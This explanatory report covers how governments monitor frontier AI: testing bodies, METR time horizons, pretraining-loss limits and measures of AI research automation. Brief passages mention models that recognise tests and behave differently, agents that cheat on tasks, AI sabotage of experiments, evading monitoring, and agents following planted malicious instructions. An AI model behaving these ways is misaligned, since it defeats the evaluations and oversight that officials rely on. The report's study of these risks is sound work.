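# How governments monitor frontier AI development to prepare for human-level and superhuman systems

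## Why governments want to see AI progress before it reaches the public

Governments monitor AI development to find out how capable the most advanced AI systems are, and how quickly they are improving, while companies are still building and testing them. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have an official body for this. These bodies rely partly on agreements with a small number of companies and partly on law. A government that thinks AI may come to match or surpass people at most intellectual work wants to know how close that is before the systems go on sale, so that it can prepare.

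A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software and answering medical questions. Laws often identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, because a company can estimate that number before anyone tests what the model can do.

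### From training run to release

Developers begin training a frontier model with pretraining, in which they feed an enormous body of text and code to a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts the weights after every batch to improve its predictions. Pretraining uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards it for solving problems whose solutions a program or a person can check. This turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out long tasks on a computer.

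Capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, run alongside this training and become more intensive near the end. Company staff do most of the testing, and outside organisations and government bodies sometimes join in. By then the developer may already be using the model internally, for example to write code and run experiments for its successor. This internal deployment can start long before the model is released, or happen without any release. Most frontier developers release a model by selling access over the internet and keep its weights private. Others publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

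AI companies have sometimes waited many months between training a model and releasing it. According to *How useful is the information you get*, an article from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. The company also kept o1, a model much better than its predecessors in some areas, secret for ten months. The article adds that competition has since pushed companies to release models fairly soon after training and evaluation, so their staff no longer learn of new capabilities much earlier than everyone else. Governments therefore have to allow for a gap of many months, though it is probably no longer usual. Such a gap would be most likely to reappear with a model valued mainly for speeding up its developer's own research, because the company could profit from the model without selling it.

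Even a short delay before governments learn of a new model can matter. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reportedly found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. In their AI governance essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) observe that a company releasing a similarly capable model to everyone without warning would probably have broken no law, though it might have done significant harm. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes an extreme case in which a developer trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists.

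### Human-level AI, superintelligence and automated research

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all of it. In US federal documents, however, "Super Intelligence" may now refer to any AI, including an ordinary chatbot. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that federal agencies are now to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications.

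AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to research and develop new AI systems. It ranges from completing a line of code for an engineer to choosing which experiments a laboratory should run. If the new systems are better at this work than their predecessors, and build better systems still, researchers call the resulting loop recursive self-improvement. Winter and Bullock think an early version is already under way, because engineers at some frontier developers have reported that current models write a significant majority of the code for the next ones. But coding is only one part of AI research, so the share of code written by models is not enough to determine how much faster the research now goes.

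Governments that see AI progress late could be badly out of date, mainly because each generation of models may shorten the time to the next. By the day a capability is released, its developer may already have moved beyond it. People also tend to misjudge this kind of growth. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year.

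### The 2021 proposal

Governments also have reasons to measure AI that do not depend on any of these prospects. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued for such measurement largely from problems governments already had. They pointed to facial recognition, faked video, biased software and recommendation systems that drew people towards extremism, all of which had spread before officials understood them. Yet these technologies had been in research for well over a decade, and much of that research was published, so anyone could have followed their progress. Governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they consulted experts only occasionally, which was too haphazard and too slow.

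The proposal separates measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, such as how well a system recognises faces. Monitoring means repeating the measurement to show changes over time. With enough repeated measurements, a government can also compare trends. For example, if AI for attacking computer systems were advancing much faster than AI for defending them, the government could fund cyber defence.

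Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor AI systems already in use, and they based their proposal on audits of facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then tested more than a hundred systems in 2019. Such audits were occasional, and the proposal would have made them continuous.

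They also wanted governments to follow new capabilities as they emerged, using counts of research papers, scores on standard tests, and the inputs to research (computing power, data, money and talent). Inputs might give the earliest warning. Language models become more capable when they are trained with more compute, so a very large training run is a sign of a capable model to come.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments lead this work. Ministries would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and search tools, while universities and companies did parts of the work under contract. Doing it in-house would build technical skill among officials and keep the results close to policymakers. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilots, such as a competition to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems. They expected the information to give early warning and help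 officials check compliance with regulation, direct research funding and compare their country's research with that of others. Without it, they predicted, policymakers would face repeated unpleasant surprises and legislate in a hurry, and industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests.

The proposal is dated because, according to a footnote, governments would examine only what is commercially available and seek no more access than an ordinary customer could get. The paper allows for companies to share confidential information about emerging security threats, but it does not propose privileged access to their internal work. That limit was reasonable for auditing facial recognition, which any customer could buy and test, but it leaves out the period between an AI system's training and its release.

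Monitoring AI development from outside a company is harder than monitoring AI use. Once a product is released, officials can buy access to it, collect reports of accidents and discrimination, and count how many firms adopt it. While a model is in development, the evidence about it (its test results, its training compute, and what the company's own engineers do with it) is inside the company. Internal deployment blurs the distinction between development and use because a model may be in heavy use every day without being available to customers, so methods for monitoring products miss it too.

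### What governments have built since

Three public bodies now do much of this work.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST in the US Commerce Department, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluates models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* carries its new official name, and according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, the administration plans to move three of its senior officials closer to the president's AI advisers.
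- The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, in some cases before release and jointly with CAISI. Winter and Bullock put its funding at roughly ten times that of its American counterpart, and report that governments of both main parties have judged it partly by how many researchers it hires from frontier developers.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. A code of practice under the Act has developers write a safety framework and a report on how each model complies with it, and in some cases they must send these documents to the Office.

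Governments now commonly ask for access to AI models before release. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements under which CAISI will evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), a presidential order in June asked for access to advanced models about a month before release, down from 90 days in a draft. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and members of Congress have proposed bills that go further.

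### Preparing without a forecast

Experts disagree about when, or whether, human-level AI will arrive, and a government might take that as a reason to wait. Winter and Bullock draw the opposite conclusion. They call their strategy radical optionality: governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend freely on the ability to make good rules later. Clark, the co-author of the 2021 proposal, presented the idea to his newsletter's readers as a third way between regulating and not regulating in *Import AI 456* (2026). The argument rests on four assumptions, which LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the announcement from the authors' own Institute for Law & AI, sets out. In brief:

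1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. "Transformative" here means bringing a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".
2. Nobody knows with any confidence what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology of that importance, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
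4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait for the capabilities to appear.

The argument depends most on the last assumption. Waiting would do little harm if a ministry could assemble a competent testing team in a month, but it cannot. Private salaries for AI researchers can exceed public ones by orders of magnitude, government hiring is slow, and sharing trade secrets through secure channels takes practice. The uncertainty in the second assumption then favours gathering information over writing detailed rules. A rule written for the wrong technology can become useless almost at once, as a 1992 American law on home taping did when the personal computer arrived. Knowing what companies are building is useful in nearly every scenario, even if progress stalls and no new rules are needed.

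Winter and Bullock overstate their case when they write that, even if the money for some measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify it many times over. That is true only if the particular measure would bring about a large improvement, and the size of the whole transition does not show that it would. The argument also does not help governments choose between two measures that are both worth funding. Basic reporting, however, can be justified without such large numbers because it takes companies little effort. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Preparing the email would have taken more effort than sending it, but the companies that commented on the rule did not object to the basic idea. Audits cost more,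 as Winter and Bullock concede.

### Two objections

Some advocates of early, strict rules worry that governments will settle for monitoring instead. A government can fund a testing institute, publish its findings and feel that it has dealt with the problem. Whittlestone and Clark anticipated a similar problem, a "measurement body" with no connection to the officials who make decisions, and proposed starting each project from a clear policy need. That may fix poor organisation, but it will not help when a minister prefers another study to a hard choice.

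Bullock (2026), restating the case in July, replies that radical optionality beats the status quo even on the strict view. The original essay adds that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so monitoring would displace little strict regulation. This argument is persuasive for the present but applies less to a time when strict rules become possible. A better safeguard is the if-then commitment, a rule that legislators pass in advance and that takes effect when a specified trigger occurs. Winter and Bullock mention it among their flexible rules.

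Restraint depends on monitoring because triggers need measurements. *The Closing Window*, which is far more willing to see governments hold AI back, proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities so that officials know when to act, ideally before systems can automate AI research. Benchmarks often miss important capabilities, as the paper acknowledges, so even a government fully prepared to act could lack a trigger it trusts.

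Others fear that monitoring is the first step to heavy regulation, because regulators who gain new powers may start to see problems that aren't there. Winter and Bullock concede that they cannot rule out abuse, but they respond that reporting duties and whistleblower protections are weak tools for an overzealous regulator, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They also leave wider emergency powers out of their programme, citing the dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

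The critics are right that monitoring can lead to regulation. Whittlestone and Clark listed faster regulation among the benefits of their scheme, and Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are hard to undo, which presumably applies to reporting regimes too. But advocates of monitoring expect that an uninformed government would regulate anyway, only later, in alarm and badly. Their historical examples support the claim that officials who don't understand a technology tend to write poor rules for it, but do not establish that officials who know less end up regulating more.

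How justified the fear is also depends on what power the government has. A company that only has to send a summary of test results every few months can still release what it likes. Requiring a month of government access before each release affects the company's timetable and gives an official who dislikes the test results a month to press for delay.

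## Measuring how fast AI capabilities are improving

If a rule takes effect when AI reaches some level of ability, officials need a number they can track over time. Scores on ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, are poorly suited to this. A rise from 60% to 80% on a coding benchmark shows that the newer model is better, but not how much more work it can do or how soon another such rise will come. Two other measures have been prominent in late 2026: the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, and pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text.

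### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the measure because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

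1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.
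3. The model attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Reviewers then look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR uses a logistic curve, which in a simple form gives the probability p of completing a task of length t as

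p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success declines on longer tasks. Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and k equal to 1. It completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to succeed four times in five should therefore give it tasks only a quarter as long as its headline horizon. METR publishes 80% horizons too, for this reason among others.

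A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from METR's contractors, who start each task without background knowledge of the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would. An employee who knew the project would be quicker, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work. Results near the horizon are uneven. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

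### The November 2026 results

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks, again with checkable answers.

The older set had become too easy. It contained 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. By May, METR was warning that the set's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new set can measure longer horizons, but METR estimated the length of some of its tasks too, so the 27-hour figure is much less certain than a horizon of one or two hours would be.

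Progress has been much faster than the original trend implied. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and Ziegler and colleagues found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached about six hours 20 months later, in November 2026. Reaching 27 hours in that time requires five doublings, or one every four months. This comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, but it fits METR's estimate that the doubling time has about halved.

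Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, but did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

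This weakness matters to a government watching for automated AI research, because researchers have to choose what to investigate. Developers can reward a model for correct answers when a program can check them. They have more trouble rewarding good choices of research direction, which can take months to judge. But METR found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may only delay automation.

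### Extending the trend

If the horizon is 27 hours now and keeps doubling every d months, it will be 27 × 2^(m/d) hours after m months. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives three and a third doublings a year, which is about a tenfold increase.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon in November 2027 | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16-fold | 432 hours | about 6,900 hours |
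| 3.6 months | about 10-fold | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 108 hours | 432 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 2,700 hours is well over a year. The forecasts differ by a factor of four for 2027 and a factor of 16 for 2028, although all three doubling times are within the range METR's data have shown since 2019.

Officials may care more about when a particular milestone arrives. Suppose a ministry wants to be ready for models that can do a month's work (160 hours). Those models are about 2.6 doublings away. They would arrive in July 2027 if the horizon doubled every three months, in August or September at METR's rate, and around March 2028 if it doubled every six months.

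An error in today's horizon distorts such forecasts less than an error in the doubling time does. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at METR's rate of progress this would shift any milestone by only a little over four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

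Doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same amount of difficulty. Recent doublings are therefore more comparable with one another than with some of the early ones, although this pattern may not hold for tasks that take several weeks.

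Even specialists have struggled to forecast a year ahead. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 13 months of progress at the current pace. November's 27 hours is close to Cotra's original 24, though the harder tasks make the two difficult to compare.

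### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, a simpler ability than finishing a task. A model reads text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. To calculate the loss, an evaluator takes a passage the model has not seen and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

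*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, after "I", a model gave "really" a probability of 0.25, then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is 0.77. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, which is about 2.15 here. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

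Companies have rarely published such figures. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), despite the advantage this gives competitors. The post reports losses for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models below 0.8.

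These differences look small because they are averages per token. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Over 100 tokens, the second model would assign the correct text a probability more than three million times as high as the first would.

Pachocki linked a loss of around 0.76 to models' first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, without specifying which. Fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027.

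Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a developer nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to the computation and data used in training, would normally suggest a slowdown.

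The second line covers less than a year, so the sevenfold figure could change considerably as new models arrive. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, lists other doubts. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation and thinks the figures should raise confidence that progress is accelerating.

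### Should perplexity set the limits?

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models' behaviour had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal in broader terms, asking companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Altman had already praised Pachocki's post and hoped that the field could agree to common limits.

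Loss is useful for early warning because a company can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, before post-training has turned the model into something that can attempt METR's tasks. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which training compute does not measure. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss to compute for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

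Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, and gave three reasons why it is a poor basis for a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the developer rewards a model for good results. Kaplan supported this with models that have similar losses but very different scores on a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists these models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score (137 against 149).

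OpenAI's own chart supports Kaplan here. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although almost three years separate them. A government that tracked only loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making almost no progress, while the time horizons METR measures kept doubling.

Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the number by changing how they arrange training or format the test. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing results, because each measures loss on its own code. Average loss also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 20, but one splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their average losses are 0.8 and 1.0. For now, outsiders can compare how steeply two companies' loss curves fall, but not the losses themselves.

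A government could deal with part of this problem by keeping a secret collection of text, having every developer run the same test on it under supervision, and measuring the loss per character instead of per token. It would still have to make sure the text had not leaked into anyone's training data.

The remaining objection is that a cap on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the cap would not limit and which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. Improving the test would not fix this, so it is the best argument against using loss alone. However, Pachocki did not propose using loss alone, and the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange might suggest. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and has offered to share data with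 OpenAI and others.

### What government bodies publish

Governments produce some of these figures themselves and get others from METR and the companies. UK AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on its own tests of models from several developers. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks on average, and by late 2025 they completed half. The institute also tested the first model that could complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. It estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

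Task length grows less than threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, compared with about tenfold at METR's November rate. The two estimates cover different kinds of work and are almost a year apart, so they do not contradict each other. But a minister who planned from the eight-month estimate would have expected far slower progress than one who used the November rate.

CAISI has mostly published evaluations of individual models, which help the US government judge how far foreign developers are behind American ones. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models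 to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews published evidence and does no testing of its own. More than 100 experts work on it, advised by a panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. The second edition, published in February 2026, concluded that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" is a stricter standard than METR's 50% success rate, so the half-hour figure is not comparable with a 27-hour horizon. Because the report is yearly, its figures also go out of date quickly. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold between editions.

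### Where measurement fails

A test saturates when models can do nearly everything in it. For a time horizon, this means that the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, so METR has to infer it from the part of the curve it can measure. The formula above shows how sensitive this estimate is to the measured success rate. With k equal to 1, a model that completes 80% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 64 hours. If the true success rate is 75%, the horizon is 48 hours, and if it is 85%, the horizon is about 91 hours. A handful of long tasks cannot distinguish between those rates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested in April 2026 that METR's chart, perhaps the most famous in AI, might soon be obsolete.

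Adding longer tasks postpones the problem, but costs more as the tasks get longer. To time three people on a single 270-hour task, METR would have to pay for 810 hours of skilled work, and a useful test set needs dozens of such tasks. Each person would need nearly seven weeks of full-time work to complete one task, and at the present rate the horizon would grow by another third in that time. Estimating task lengths is far cheaper, and evaluators will probably rely on it more and more, but any errors in the estimates would make the scale less accurate.

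Results also depend on how much effort goes into the test. Before testing each model, METR tries different supporting software with it on a small set of practice tasks, and afterwards it checks that the model had a large enough token budget. An evaluator who skips these steps may underestimate what the model can do for its users. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found signs of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The exception was an index built on a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. A government institute that tested models this way might have missed the acceleration.

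Other tests make models look more useful than they are. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of repairs to real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Time horizons have the same weakness because they also rely on automatically marked tasks. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) found that recent models are increasingly able to recognise tests, and they may behave differently when they do.

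METR's published record is also incomplete and lags behind model releases. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, METR does not have the staff to cover every notable model, and it publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public. In May 2026, its list still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A model that a company uses only internally would not appear on the list.

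## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue at the same pace. Research drives much of AI progress, so if AI systems are speeding up research, future progress will be faster than past trends suggest. The error is hard to notice at first. Suppose the longest time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so that ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take three years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the third arrives only a month early, but the tenth arrives a year early. A ministry that tracked only capability scores might see nothing unusual for most of the first year, yet have a third less time to prepare than it had planned.

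*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far companies could automate AI research. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had described early signs of recursive self-improvement in current systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, ranging from test scores to counts of incidents in which AI systems sabotage experiments. It recommends using several together because each is imperfect.

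### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

The share of code that AI writes is one of the easiest figures to report. Alphabet, for example, puts it at half of all new code at Google, as Chan and colleagues note. But a share of the work doesn't show how much faster the whole job goes, because the parts that AI leaves alone soon take up most of the time. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up S as

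S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI takes over, counted in the hours it used to take people, and s is how many times faster AI does it. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest is unchanged. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 20 hours of human work and 8 hours of AI work, so research speeds up about 3.6 times, not ten.

| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
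|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The last few per cent of automation matter most. If the share of a company's AI research done by AI rises from 95% to 99%, the maximum possible speed-up increases fivefold, but an official might think little had changed.

The share used in the formula must also be a share of all research work, not just of coding. If coding took up 40% of researchers' time and AI did all of it ten times as fast, research overall would go only about 1.6 times as fast.

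Counting code can also mislead. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) suggests the count could be inflated because AI writes more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, or because it produces code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5–20% as much as ordinary code. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and adds 700 lines from AI, each worth a tenth as much, AI writes nearly 90% of the code and total output is eight times as large, but that output is worth only 1.7 times as much as before.

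### Work that nobody reviews

A government could also ask companies how much AI-generated work they use without human review. Under Amdahl's law, human review is one of the steps that limit how much AI can speed up research, so a company in a hurry has a reason to cut it.

A company might review less of its AI systems' work because the systems have become reliable or because it is accepting more mistakes, and the share of unreviewed work can't be used to tell which. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest checking past AI-generated code and analyses for defects, and comparing how often defects occur in work that received more and less review. This takes a lot of effort, so a simpler start would be a list of the actions that AI systems may take without a person's approval.

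Reviewers may also approve work they don't understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) surveys what the two leading American companies publish. Anthropic reports on productivity, AI's role in development, and its staff's ability to oversee AI agents and intervene. OpenAI's measures include how quickly its researchers run experiments and how often people have to help agents with tasks of different lengths. Neither company measures how well its staff understand the work.

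### How much faster researchers work

Controlled trials measure most directly how much AI speeds up work. In the best-known one, which METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved greatly since then and the trial was too small to show what would happen in other workplaces. The developers' mistaken impression still matters, because most newer figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. New trials are harder to run, since people who rely on AI are reluctant to do half their tasks without it.

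In a survey of technology workers published in May 2026, METR (2026) tried to reduce this problem by asking separately about speed (how much faster people finish their tasks) and value (how much more useful their work is to them, their team or their managers). According to Clawdbytes (2026), the median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, up from 1.3 a year earlier. Speed comes out higher partly because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before.

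Estimates for Anthropic's staff have varied even more. After Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that employees who had thought about the question in detail estimated that their labour had sped up by closer to 1.5 times. The article still describes careful surveys of staff and managers as one of the best methods available.

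METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier survey as part of the company's February risk report and judged that it was not careful enough. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model in question carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but only because other evidence supported this conclusion.

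### Tests of research skills

Tests can give earlier warning than surveys because evaluators can run them before a model has changed how anyone works. In some of the tests that Chan and colleagues list, models carry out machine-learning experiments or reproduce published papers. But most of the tests cover software engineering tasks with clear goals and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. High scores therefore show that automation is getting closer but don't measure how close it is.

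There is less evidence about how well AI systems choose what to investigate. Models designed poor tests for METR, but in an earlier experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

Chan and colleagues also propose comparing the performance of AI systems alone, people alone, and mixed teams. If mixed teams did better than AI alone, people would still be contributing. The comparison is expensive, and its results depend on which people take part.

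### Compute and unreleased models

A company's computing records are easier to audit than its employees' impressions. Developers divide their compute between serving customers, training new models and running experiments, and AI agents that do research also need compute. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute towards a company's internal use of its models. They also propose tracking compute as a share of all research spending, since a company that replaces staff with AI will spend relatively more on chips. That share can also rise for other reasons, such as an unusually large training run. Both figures are commercially sensitive, so they suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals.

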